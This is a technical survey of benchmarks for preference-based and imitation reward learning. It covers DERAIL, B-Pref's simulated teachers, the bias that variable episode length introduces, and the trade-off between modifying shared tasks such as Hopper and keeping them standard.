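In RiskyPath, the agent can reach a goal worth 1 point by a safe route of two moves, or try a shortcut. The shortcut leads straight to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 points the other half. On average the shortcut earns (1 − 100) / 2 = −49.5, but its best outcome beats the safe route because the agent arrives sooner. The task tests for a known flaw in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations. The flaw is that the method assumes the demonstrator can control how chance events turn out. The method did poorly on RiskyPath, and a later version that corrects the flaw did well.

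NoisyObs is a 5 × 5 grid where the agent starts in a corner and earns reward for staying in the centre. The agent observes its two coordinates along with 20 random numbers, which it must learn to ignore.

Branching presents 10 choices in a row, each with two options. A single wrong choice leads to a dead end and no reward, so an agent that acts at random succeeds once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes.

In ProcGoal, the agent and its goal appear at random positions on a large grid, 10 moves apart. The agent observes both positions, and at each step it loses points equal to its distance from the goal. Most starting positions are new to the agent, so it has to learn a general rule for moving towards the goal.

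In four of the remaining tasks, the agent follows a curve (Parabola), decides which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum (LargestSum), sorts four numbers by swapping them (Sort), or starts from a position that the demonstrator never visited (InitShift). The two versions of EarlyTerm test how methods handle episodes that can end early.

Freire and colleagues ran six learning methods, some in several implementations, with 15 random seeds and 500,000 training steps per run. They left most settings at their defaults and scaled each score so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best policy gets 1:

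score = (agent's return − random return) / (best return − random return).

The preference learner was an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method, with labels computed from the true reward. It was the only method to succeed on InitShift, because the demonstrations contained nothing about the agent's starting position. On Branching it scored lower than the methods that learn from demonstrations, and the researchers concluded that it probably explored too little. This comparison is uneven because those methods had 500,000 steps of expert behaviour to copy, while the preference learner had to find the path itself. An agent acting at random for the same number of steps would complete 50,000 episodes and reach the goal about 49 times. All the other episodes earn nothing, so comparing them with each other gives the learner no information.

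The researchers also suspected a more general problem. When the agent reaches a very good state halfway through training, the reward model has never seen that state, so its output there is arbitrary and probably lower than for familiar, fairly good states. The agent then learns to avoid the new state, and the teacher never gets the comparisons that would correct the mistake.

They tried three repairs, each meant to make the compared behaviour more varied.

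| Repair | What changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower training | The policy changes more slowly, so it keeps acting randomly for longer | Modest gain on Branching |
| Random actions | The agent acts at random 10% of the time while recording behaviour for comparison | Gains on Branching and LargestSum; similar or better on every other task |
| Exploration bonus | The agent earns extra reward for states and actions that are rare in the comparisons so far | Gains on Branching and LargestSum; poor results on Parabola and ProcGoal |

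The researchers think the bonus made the agent explore too much in the two tasks with large state spaces. They would have missed this problem if they had tested only on Branching.

These results come from a single 2020 implementation that the researchers had not tuned. Later methods explore more deliberately. PEBBLE (2021) has the agent visit as many different states as possible before the first comparison, and Xinran Liang and colleagues (2022) proposed a bonus for visiting states where the reward model is uncertain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* added these techniques to a standard preference learner on the tomato grid, but early in training the learner still scored lower than the paper's own method. That method has the advantage of starting from a hand-written reward.

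None of the later grid-world papers described here uses DERAIL. Its tasks are still available in seals, an open-source collection of environments that also includes modified versions of the standard robot tasks.

### The argument over small tasks

Results on small tasks may predict little about results on large ones. Freire and colleagues accept that their tasks are less realistic than full-scale tests and present them as a complement. A method can also depend on calculations that are only possible in a small environment. Computing regret, for example, requires the value of every state under the best policy, so the tomato-grid paper labels its comparisons by return. The same paper proves guarantees for a version of its algorithm that tracks every policy that could still be the best one. The experiments omit this tracking because it is intractable in the paper's larger environments, so the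 guarantees don't apply to them.

A method's results on small tasks can also be a poor guide to its results on large ones, and vice versa. The method from *Residual Reward Models* did well on robot-arm tasks in its own paper but badly on the tomato grid. This is probably because the hand-written reward in the robot tasks already led the agent towards the real goal, while the one in the tomato grid led it to the sprinkler.

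Defenders of small tasks reply that these tasks are meant for finding faults that are hard to see in large ones. The tomato grid partly supports this. The standard preference learner was also unstable in the traffic simulation and in a pandemic policy simulation, where the agent observes 312 numbers at each step. But the authors could trace the problem to a specific error in the learned reward only in the tomato grid. They suspect that similar errors explain the poor results elsewhere, but they haven't shown it.

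A failure on a small task is therefore more informative than a success, because it reveals a real weakness, although some large tasks may never expose it. Branching gives no reward for partial progress, whereas Lee and colleagues chose tasks for B-Pref in which nearly every step gives some reward. A learner that explores too little could still do well on Walker-walk, because even clumsy attempts differ enough for the teacher to rank them. It would be more likely to fail on a robot task that gives a reward only when the job is finished.

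## The case for episodes of fixed length

In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the agent can end an episode early, and it can learn something about the goal from this without the teacher's help. Two of DERAIL's tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, isolate this problem.

The objection to tasks that can end an episode early is that researchers want preference learning for goals nobody has managed to write down, whereas whoever wrote Hopper's termination rule knew the goal. The rule's limits on height and tilt already separate much bad behaviour from good. An agent trained under the rule learns part of the goal from it rather than from preferences, so the agent's score may overstate how well the same method would do on a new task without such a rule.

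Christiano and colleagues reported removing termination conditions because these "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable". The developers of the imitation library agree. They argue that learning the sign of the reward is enough to solve CartPole or MountainCar but predicts very little about real tasks, which seldom have such an informative ending. *imitation* (2022), the paper that describes the library, also advises against these environments and notes that they have confounded earlier evaluations.

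The objection does not apply to many common benchmarks, including all four B-Pref tasks, because their episodes always run to the horizon. The dispute is mostly about Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Lunar Lander and small tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal.

### What Christiano and colleagues changed

In the standard versions of the robot tasks, an episode ended when certain quantities left a set range, for instance because the robot fell. Christiano and colleagues let the episode continue and added a penalty whenever those quantities were outside the range. The agent never saw this penalty directly and had to learn it.

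The human labellers worked from written instructions instead. For Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the centre of the robot moved further to the right, and to consider the centre's height only if the clips were roughly tied. Taken literally, these instructions favour a robot that slides quickly along the ground over one that hops slowly. The labellers and the program may therefore have treated falls quite differently.

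Atari games usually end when the player runs out of lives. The researchers still reset the game at that point, but they hid the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. When a program supplied the labels, it applied a penalty wherever an episode had ended, except in Pong, presumably because a game of Pong ends when either player reaches 21 points and so doesn't always end in failure. Human labellers followed a similar rule, treating a clip that showed the agent dying as definitely bad and a clip that began after the death as average play.

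The paper's appendix also lists ending an episode at each lost life among the standard settings for the Atari agents, which is hard to reconcile with withholding that signal.

Some of their changes had nothing to do with episode length. They dropped the penalty for large torques because a person watching a clip can't see torques, so a reward that includes them is a poor model of what the person prefers. On the Atari screens, they covered the scores, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, and the speedometer in Enduro.

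Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their method, such as choosing comparisons at random or using single frames instead of clips, but none restored the termination rules, so they did not measure how much those rules had been helping. The case for removing the rules therefore depends on a mathematical argument and on experiments by other researchers.

### What comparisons cannot determine

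As the Bradley-Terry example showed, adding a constant c to a reward model's output at every step makes no difference when both segments have the same length, here k steps:

(R(A) + kc) − (R(B) + kc) = R(A) − R(B).

More comparisons therefore can't determine c. In a trained network, its value comes from the random starting weights, details of the fitting procedure or how the researcher rescales the outputs.

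Now consider the return. If an episode lasts L steps and has a return of G, adding c at every step changes the return to

G + cL.

With a fixed horizon T, every episode has length L = T, so adding a constant c to the reward at each step raises every policy's return by cT, and the best policy remains the best. If episodes can end early, the agent can influence L, so a positive c rewards it for prolonging the episode and a negative c rewards it for ending the episode sooner.

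Suppose a robot's true reward is +1 for each step it stays upright, and the horizon is 1,000 steps. One policy keeps the robot upright throughout, and another lets it fall at step 100, which ends the episode. The table compares the two policies for different values of c.

| Constant added (c) | Reward per upright step | Return if upright throughout | Return if it falls at step 100 | Better policy |
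| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1 | 1,000 | 100 | Staying upright |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −2 | −1 | −1,000 | −100 | Falling |

The teacher can't help the learner choose between these rows, because every clip shows an upright robot and every comparison between clips of equal length is a tie.

If the researcher removes termination, the second robot lies on the ground for the remaining 900 steps. If the true reward for each of those steps is 0, the returns are still 1,000 and 100. After a shift of −2, each upright step earns −1 and each fallen step earns −2, so the returns are −1,000 and −100 − 1,800 = −1,900. The upright robot's return is 900 points higher in both cases. The teacher can also now compare upright and fallen clips, so the information that falling is bad comes from the labels instead of the termination rule. A 50-step clip of an upright robot is worth 50 points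 more than a 50-step clip of a fallen one, whatever the value of c.

Discounting makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues used on the robot tasks, a reward of +1 per step gives a return of about 199 for staying upright and about 79 for falling at step 100. At −1 per step, the returns are about −199 and −79, so falling is still better.

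Rescaling the outputs to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem either, because it sets c regardless of whether long episodes are good. This did no harm in their experiments because the episodes had a fixed length. In standard Hopper, a robot that earned a steady 3 points per step would receive 0 per step after the same rescaling, so falling would not reduce its total reward.

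In tasks that end with success, by contrast, a negative reward at every step helps the agent learn. In MountainCar, the agent can stop these negative rewards only by reaching the top of the hill. A positive reward at every step would teach it to stay in the valley.

When the teacher compares whole episodes of different lengths, the difference in their returns is G₁ − G₂ + c(L₁ − L₂). Like Hopper's alive bonus, c doesn't cancel, so the teacher's answers contain information about c.

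### Evidence from imitation learning

The best-known experiments on this problem concern imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's demonstrations. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. This method trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, a common choice of reward is

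−log(1 − D),

which is never negative.

Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave D = 0.5 for every step. The agent therefore always received the same positive reward, about 0.69, and no information from demonstrations. On Hopper, it still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. This was better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the expert's actions directly.

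A Hopper that stands still for a full episode also earns a return of 1,000, so the robot could have reached this score under the constant reward by learning not to fall, without hopping. That makes the result less impressive as robot control, but it supports the objection to termination, because an agent that had learned nothing from the expert outscored one that had.

The same reward does harm when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight from start to middle to goal, but the agent can also step back from the middle to the start. They calculate a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, about 0.48 for the last and close to 0 for the step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route has a return of about 0.77. A route that steps back once has a return of about 1.06, because the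 agent collects the 0.30 twice. The agent therefore gets a higher return by delaying, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as something the expert never did.

The same failure occurred with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks. With this reward, GAIL failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations. Another common reward, log D, causes the opposite problem. It is never positive, so it pushes agents to end episodes early in tasks where they should survive.

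EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− test for this problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the horizon of 10 steps, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep moving in the first task and end the episode in the second. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−, and the third did the reverse.

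All three implementations were supposed to be of the same algorithm. A researcher who tested only on EarlyTerm+ would have ranked the third implementation last, and one who tested only on EarlyTerm− would have ranked it first. The developers of imitation cite such reversals as a reason to distrust comparisons in these environments. A method whose built-in bias happens to match the task can beat an unbiased method, and the difference does not measure how well either learns from people.

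The effect has limits. In the blog post *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) removed the part of GAIL's training that uses demonstrations, which left a discriminator that penalised every step equally. In small mazes that the agent saw as images, this agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while a version with access to demonstrations failed. In a maze where lava also ended the episode, it learned nothing, because touching lava stopped the penalties just as reaching the goal did. The effect was smaller in tasks such as Hopper and Walker, where the agent also saw images. Several fixed rewards failed too, although they should have worked in theory, and she suggests image observations, the discount factor or insufficient tuning as possible reasons. These results are tentative, with only three runs per setting, but they indicate that a helpful termination rule doesn't guarantee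 a good score.

### What happened to the preference learner

Freire and colleagues also ran a preference learner on the EarlyTerm tasks, and its results are the most direct evidence for fixed-length episodes in preference-based reinforcement learning. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than random behaviour. The implementation compared segments of equal length and ignored termination. Since every step in a task earns the same reward, all segments had the same total reward and the comparisons contained no information. The reward model therefore kept its random starting values throughout training, and a run succeeded if those values happened to favour the right behaviour.

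This is what the argument about c predicts, but it differs from the result for GAIL. GAIL's reward formula can fix the sign of the reward in advance, so the bias points the same way in every run. A typical preference learner's reward has no fixed sign, so its bias can vary between runs, which makes scores noisy instead of consistently too high or too low. Averaging over many runs would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't show how much of the average came from the teacher.

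EarlyTerm is also an extreme case, since the teacher's comparisons contain no useful information. On Hopper, the comparisons at least show which clips are faster. A reward model trained on them may learn to reward speed and still have an unhelpful c, or it may get a helpful c by chance. The algebra proves that the problem can occur on robot tasks, but none of these experiments measures how much termination adds to a preference learner's score there.

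### Ways to fix the length

Researchers who want equal episodes have several options, which differ mainly in what happens after a failure:

- They can replace termination with a penalty, as Christiano and colleagues did.
- They can let the episode continue and pay an alive bonus only while the robot is healthy. David Lindner and colleagues use an alive bonus in their modified tasks.
- They can switch off the health check and otherwise keep the task's own reward.
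- They can move the agent to an absorbing state and fill the remaining steps with a fixed observation and reward.
- They can use an environment that somebody else has already modified, such as those in the seals collection.

With a fixed horizon, a penalty and a bonus can be equivalent. Suppose a robot is healthy for h of 1,000 steps. A bonus of 1 per healthy step adds h to its return, while a penalty of 1 per unhealthy step subtracts 1,000 − h. The two returns always differ by 1,000, so the best policy is the same, and so are a simulated teacher's answers about segments of equal length. Scores from two papers that used these two versions would still differ by 1,000 points for identical behaviour.

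Switching off Hopper's health check produces the bonus version automatically, since Gymnasium gives the alive bonus only on healthy steps. The rest of the reward is unchanged, so a fallen robot can still earn points for moving forward. Before any penalty for effort, a robot that drags itself along the ground at 1 metre per second earns as much as one that stands still. In the standard task, the episode would end before the robot could do this. Removing termination can therefore make new behaviour worthwhile, and the researcher has to decide whether the reward should discourage it.

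Padding with an absorbing state needs more care. One of the test environments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* is a simulation of insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, with a horizon of 5,760 steps. If the patient dies, all observations, actions and rewards are zero for the rest of the episode. To avoid running out of memory, the researchers cut each episode into three segments of 1,920 steps and discarded any segment that fell entirely after the patient's death. If the patient dies at step 1,000, for example, the first segment contains 920 padded steps, and the learner gets no comparisons involving the other two.

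A padded reward of zero isn't always neutral. If each step of life earned −1, a patient who died at step 1,000 would have a return of −1,000, and one who survived would have −5,760. Padding can also leave the original problem in place. If the software fixes the reward at zero after a failure, a constant in the learned reward affects only the steps before the failure, and the return is G + cL again, just as it is under the usual convention for termination. For padding to help, the reward model must assign a value to the absorbing state, and the teacher's comparisons must include enough padded steps for the model to learn that value.

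Kostrikov and colleagues did something similar for imitation learning. They added an extra number to the agent's observation, set to 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and let the discriminator learn a reward for that state. The learned reward can then reflect whether the expert tends to reach the end of an episode or avoid it, so the researcher no longer has to choose a reward with the right sign. On the robot-arm tasks, their method quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

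The developers of imitation accept that this corrects the bias but say it leaves the information leak in place. The environment still marks certain states as endings, and every algorithm can now exploit the mark equally well. Comparisons between algorithms become fairer, but the scores are still a poor guide to how a method would do without the mark.

The seals collection, which Gleave, Freire and colleagues (2020) released as the *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, is designed to remove the leak itself. Its modified MuJoCo tasks never end early. According to Dsouza, the change consists of switching off the health check, and the CartPole version never reports that an episode is over. Observations in seals also contain everything needed to calculate the reward, since a reward model can't learn a quantity that depends on information missing from its input. The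 Atari games have episodes of constant length, but most of them still show the score.

A fixed episode length is less natural in a task that the agent can complete. Dsouza points out that the agent still has the same actions available after reaching the goal, so it is unclear what it should do next. The designer has to decide whether the agent should wait there, keep earning reward or do something else, and each choice adds a requirement that wasn't in the original task.

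Fixed-length episodes also make training slower, as the developers of imitation acknowledge. Ending an episode early removes stretches in which the agent's actions no longer make much difference. If an untrained Hopper falls at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode and can't get up, the remaining 900 steps show it lying on the ground.

### The rule in the imitation library

By default, the imitation library blocks GAIL, the related AIRL and the preference learner of Christiano and colleagues from training in environments where episodes vary in length. This check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning or to DAgger, another method that learns from an expert's actions. Both learn from individual steps instead of episodes, so they can't exploit the end of an episode.

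Users can turn the check off by setting `allow_variable_horizon=True`. The developers don't officially support this, and they say they won't tune their algorithms for variable-horizon environments because that wouldn't be real progress. They do accept the setting for research on the bias itself, such as comparing fixed and variable horizons, and for software tests that only confirm that the code still runs.

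They also allow episodes of variable length when the termination rule is trivial and the goal is complex. Their example is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's Cube, with the episode ending if the robot falls over. The rule still helps the learner, but almost all of the task remains to be learned. They ask researchers to disclose the rule prominently. Hopper would be hard to justify this way, since staying upright is a large part of what the robot has to learn.

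## The case for leaving shared tasks unchanged

A researcher who follows the imitation library's rule has to modify Hopper, Walker2d or Ant before using them. Two groups may modify them differently, and each then has a task that nobody else has run. Readers can't compare scores on these variants with scores from older papers. They also can't easily tell whether a new method did well because it learns well or because the variant happens to suit it.

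Defenders of shared tasks can accept that termination gives the learner a hint and still argue that a known flaw in a task everyone runs does less harm than unnoticed differences between tasks that share a name. Once readers know that a motionless Hopper earns 1,000 points, they can allow for it when they read any paper's Hopper scores. A private variant has quirks too, but few people will run it often enough to find them.

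Some real tasks also end when the agent fails. A legged robot may break when it falls, or a sensor may cut its motors. An agent that learns from such an ending in simulation uses information it would also have in the real world. If a researcher removes the ending, the teacher has to compare clips of a robot lying on the ground, which real training might never produce. The developers of the imitation library would reply that the ending of a real task seldom reveals so much about the goal.

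Researchers can avoid private variants by choosing tasks whose episodes already have a fixed length, or by running tasks such as Hopper with their default termination conditions.

### B-Pref's tasks and rules

B-Pref is the main example of a benchmark whose episodes all have the same length. Lee and colleagues built it because papers tested their methods differently, which made it hard to compare the methods or see the effect of a design decision. The agent can't end an episode early in Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk, Button Press or Sweep Into, so adding a constant to the learned reward does no harm. This benefit seems accidental, since their stated reasons for choosing these tasks concern dense rewards and simple observations.

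*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, calls B-Pref the first benchmark for evaluating preference-based methods consistently without expensive human feedback. DERAIL came out a year before B-Pref, but Lee and colleagues regard its tasks as simple diagnostics.

The protocol also sets the length of the segments the teacher compares. They last 50 steps in the walking tasks and 25 in the robot-arm tasks, and a footnote rules out comparing segments of different lengths. This causes no problem when every episode is long. In default Hopper, however, an episode in which the robot falls after 30 steps is too short to provide a 50-step segment, so the teacher would never see the worst attempts.

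### The six simulated teachers

Earlier papers mostly used a simulated teacher that always prefers the segment with the larger total reward. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and wrote a program that can also answer inconsistently, make slips, decline to answer, call a tie or give more weight to the end of a clip. For a segment A of H steps with rewards r₁ to r_H, the program first computes a weighted total,

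R(A) = γᴴ⁻¹r₁ + γᴴ⁻²r₂ + … + r_H.

Unlike ordinary discounting, this makes the earlier rewards count for less. The program then prefers A to B with probability

exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))).

At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows the teacher becomes perfectly consistent. Before using this formula, the program checks whether to skip the question or call a tie. Afterwards, it reverses the answer with probability ε. Each of the other five teachers differs from Oracle in one setting, so researchers can see the effect of each kind of error separately.

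| Teacher | Setting | How it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | β unlimited, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always prefers the larger total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Prefers the larger total more often than not, and more reliably when the gap is wide |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Skip threshold of 0.1 | Declines to answer when both segments are poor |
| Equal | Tie threshold of 0.1 | Calls a tie when the totals are close |
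| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |

The paper's appendix lists ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to Oracle. This is probably a misprint, because the main text and the code that Lee and colleagues released both use 0.1. The code also calls Stoc the "Noisy" teacher.

Myopic's setting puts about 65% of the weight in a 50-step segment on the last 10 steps and about 7% on the first 25. This teacher would score a walker that stumbles early and recovers almost as highly as one that never stumbled.

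For Skip and Equal, the program turns the setting of 0.1 into a number of points:

threshold = 0.1 × (segment length / episode length) × the current policy's average return.

If a Walker-walk policy has an average return of 600, an average 50-step segment earns 30 points and the threshold, which rises as the agent improves, is 3. Skip gives no preference if neither segment earns 3 points, and Equal records a tie if the totals differ by less than 3.

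This formula assumes that episodes run their full length. For example, a Hopper that moves at 2 metres per second and falls after 300 steps has a return of about 900, or 150 points per 50-step segment. A tenth of a segment's return is 15 points, but the formula takes the horizon of 1,000 steps as the episode length and gives a threshold of 4.5. The fall alone would make Equal label far fewer pairs as ties than its setting suggests.

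Another argument for leaving tasks unchanged is that Stoc's reliability depends on the size of the rewards. A segment can earn up to 50 points in Walker-walk and up to 250 in Button Press. If two segments differ by 2% of the maximum, the gap is 1 point in Walker-walk, where Stoc picks the better segment 73% of the time, and 5 points in Button Press, where it does so 99% of the time. Multiplying a task's reward by 10 would leave Oracle's answers unchanged but make Stoc almost always right. A researcher who rescales a reward for convenience therefore also changes how often Stoc makes mistakes.

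### PEBBLE against PrefPPO

Lee and colleagues used B-Pref to compare two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' method, with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. PPO learns only from behaviour that the current policy has just produced, then discards it. PEBBLE uses SAC, an algorithm that stores past behaviour and keeps learning from it. Because the stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model, PEBBLE recalculates them all whenever the model changes. It also explores widely before the first comparison, so the first clips show varied behaviour.

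To test the methods fairly, the researchers gave PrefPPO the same kind of exploratory start and the same rule for choosing comparisons, and tuned every method separately for each task. Budgets ranged from 500 to 2,000 comparisons on the walking tasks, and PEBBLE received 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. Christiano and colleagues measured 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and at that rate a person would need 17 to 28 hours for 20,000 comparisons.

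The scores are normalised returns on the walking tasks and success rates on the arm tasks. For each setting, the researchers ran ten training runs and took the interquartile mean, which drops roughly the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This keeps one lucky or failed run from deciding the result.

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, with the largest gains on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which can give wrong ones. On Quadruped-walk, Equal and Skip helped more than Oracle, so labeling two clips as about equally good can be more useful than forcing a choice. Training on softened labels, which treat each answer as 95% certain, brought only a marginal gain.

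Lee and colleagues present these results as graphs, without a table of scores. This is an odd omission for a benchmark meant to make papers comparable, because anyone comparing a new method with these results has to read values off a plot or rerun the code.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) gives normalised returns for PEBBLE and PrefPPO, averaged over ten runs. In three settings, PEBBLE scored 0.85, 0.74 and 0.52 with Oracle; 0.76, 0.61 and 0.46 with Mistake; and 0.81, 0.69 and 0.45 with Stoc. PrefPPO's scores in three settings fell from 1.0, 0.95 and 0.93 with Oracle to 0.92, 0.83 and 0.83 with Mistake. These ratios show how much each method loses from wrong labels, but they don't rank the two methods, because each ratio also depends on the agent in its denominator.

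PEBBLE's runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.21 for these scores, so any one of its losses could be chance. PrefPPO's runs varied much less, which makes its losses more convincing. In a setting where PEBBLE scored only 0.21 with Oracle, Mistake made practically no difference. PEBBLE scored higher with Equal than with Oracle in each of the first three settings (0.88, 0.84 and 0.67 with Equal), which also supports the finding about ties.

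A shared protocol also lets researchers change one part of a method and attribute the difference in score to that part. Lee and colleagues varied the rule for choosing which pairs to compare. On Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE learned more from pairs on which the reward model was uncertain than from pairs chosen at random. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible was no better than choosing them at random. Requesting more of the comparisons early or late in training, instead of at a steady rate, also made little difference on most tasks.

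### How closely later papers follow B-Pref

A later paper, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, stays close to B-Pref's protocol. It keeps all four tasks, all six teachers, ten runs and normalised returns. It adds Cheetah-run and a wider range of budgets, and reports means and standard deviations instead of interquartile means. Readers can still compare its scores with B-Pref's on the shared tasks, at least roughly.

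Driss and colleagues (2025) say they follow the B-Pref protocol, but they change more of it. They replace the arm tasks with navigation tasks and use 100 comparisons on Walker-walk, where B-Pref's smallest budget is 500. They also use a different teacher, which picks a segment at random when two have similar returns. B-Pref's Equal teacher labels such segments as tied, which gives the learner useful information, whereas a random pick adds noise. The change is reasonable because people answer inconsistently when segments look alike, but readers can infer little about a method's score with one teacher from its score with the other.

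Neither paper changed the walking tasks, but only one reported scores that can be compared with B-Pref's. To get comparable results, researchers therefore have to keep the tasks unchanged and also use the same teacher, budget and scoring method.

### Running Hopper with its default ending

Other researchers use tasks that can end early and leave them as they are. Zhang and Ying (2025) tested Sign-SZPO on the current Gymnasium versions of Hopper and HalfCheetah. They report the default horizon of 1,000 steps and mention no change to Hopper's health check, which is on by default, so early termination was almost certainly on.

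Sign-SZPO has no reward model. At each update, it adds a small random change to the policy network, runs one episode with the old policy and one with the changed policy, and asks 101 simulated judges which whole episode is better. It then moves the network in the direction of the change if most judges prefer the changed policy, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The experiment ran 1,000 updates with each of 50 random seeds.

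Whole-episode comparisons can reveal a lot through episode length. Suppose two Hoppers both move at 2 metres per second, but one falls after 300 steps and the other after 600. Clips from before the falls look the same, so a teacher comparing short segments would see a tie. The full episodes earn about 900 and 1,800 points. With the judges' formula, each judge prefers the longer episode with probability

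1 / (1 + exp(−0.001 × 900)) ≈ 0.71.

On average, about 72 of the 101 judges would choose it, so the majority would almost never get it wrong.

This leak is weaker than the one that affects reward models, because a method without a reward model has no learned reward to collect by prolonging or shortening an episode. If Zhang and Ying had switched off termination and the fallen robots had lain motionless, the returns would still have been about 900 and 1,800, and the judges would have given the same answers. With or without termination, the learner finds out from the judges that falling is bad.

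Even so, a learner might do well on some of these tasks with little help from the judges. The clearest case is CartPole, which Zhang and Ying also use. The standard reward is 1 point per step until the pole drops, so the return is the length of the episode. Ranking episodes by length would give the same preferences as a perfectly reliable teacher. The agent can count its own steps, so a good score on unchanged CartPole is poor evidence that a method can learn what people want.

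Hopper's return depends on distance as well as episode length. Sign-SZPO's average return of 3,055 requires at least 16 metres of travel. But the judges may not have taught the policy to move forward, because Zhang and Ying first trained an expert on the true reward, recorded 30 of its episodes and taught every method's policy to imitate them. A policy that already hops forward covers more ground just by falling later. The paper doesn't include a test with judges who always prefer the longer episode, which would show how much of the score comes from length alone.

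The table gives the average returns of all five methods when judges follow the formula above, with a multiplier of 0.003 instead of 0.001 for HalfCheetah. ZPG is an earlier method by the same authors that estimates the difference in return from the share of judges on each side. The evolution strategy makes random changes to the policy and keeps whichever version the judges prefer.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
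| --- | --- | --- |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 3,079 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 3,055 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 1,250 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 1,858 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 9 | 195 |

Online DPO did about three times as well as the evolution strategy on HalfCheetah, where episodes can't end early, but clearly worse on Hopper. Termination and the alive bonus might explain this, since the evolution strategy's random changes to the policy may be enough to find one that doesn't fall. But the robots also differ in other ways, and only a run of Hopper without termination could separate the causes.

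The low score of the reward-model method is just as hard to interpret. A reward model with mostly negative outputs would train a Hopper to fall early, and a return of 195 is consistent with this. But the method also failed on HalfCheetah, where falling early is impossible. Zhang and Ying attribute the failure to a reward model that had too little data to capture the true reward well. They trained it only on episodes from the starting policy, whereas PrefPPO collects new comparisons as the agent improves. Both are PPO versions of Christiano and colleagues' method, so a reader could easily mistake one for the other.

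Zhang and Ying's work also shows that two papers can use the same unchanged task but test methods under different conditions. Assmus and colleagues (2026), who include both Zhang and Ying, also use HalfCheetah, with 1,000 as one of their horizons. For methods that compare whole episodes, they multiply the difference in return by 10 divided by the horizon. At this horizon the multiplier is 0.01, compared with 0.003 in the earlier paper. If one episode earns 300 points more than another, a judge picks it 95% of the time in the later paper and 71% of the time in the earlier one. The later paper also starts from random policies instead of imitations of an expert.

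### What fixed-length tasks leave out

Tasks that always run to the horizon avoid the leak without modification, so they are easier to defend. A researcher who uses only these tasks gives up Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Lunar Lander in their default forms. The remaining tasks still test balance, but a fall doesn't end the episode, so a Control Suite walker can try to get up.

B-Pref's tasks don't end on failure, which matters for any method meant for tasks that do. PEBBLE and PrefPPO in B-Pref limit each output of the reward model to between −1 and 1, and the comparisons don't determine whether typical outputs are positive or negative. The sign is harmless on B-Pref's tasks, but on a robot that has to stop when it falls, it could determine whether the agent tries to stay up. A method could therefore do well on all four tasks and still have a serious fault that none of them can reveal.

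Assmus and colleagues similarly narrowed their experiment by leaving out MuJoCo tasks in which episodes very often end early. They were varying the horizon, which makes little difference to a robot that usually falls long before reaching it. They could have included these tasks by switching off termination, but the results would then have applied to modified versions. Leaving them out let the experiment use only standard tasks, but it couldn't test how well the method works when failures are frequent and end the episode.

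## How a changed horizon or reward alters scores and rankings

Because returns grow with the horizon, researchers need to compare the average reward per step when horizons differ, but this average can also depend on the horizon. For example, a HalfCheetah might take 50 steps to speed up from a standstill, averaging 2.5 metres per second, and then run at 5 metres per second. Ignoring the penalty for effort, it would earn 3.75 points per step over 100 steps and about 4.9 over 1,000 steps with the same behaviour. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, the average can drop as the horizon grows. If researchers divide the return by the horizon, a robot that always falls at step 300 has a 70% lower average at a horizon of 1,000 than at a horizon of 300.

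The horizon can also change which behaviour is best. Pardo and colleagues built a grid world with a goal worth 50 points in the top-right corner and another worth 20 in the bottom-left. The agent loses 1 point per move and none for staying put, and the episode ends after 3 steps. If the grid is 5 × 5, a cell two moves from the smaller goal is six moves from the larger one. From that cell, the best return is 18 with 3 steps, from reaching the smaller goal, and 44 with 6 steps, from reaching the larger one. An agent that always heads for the larger goal would get the best possible score with 6 steps but −3 with 3 steps, which is worse than standing still.

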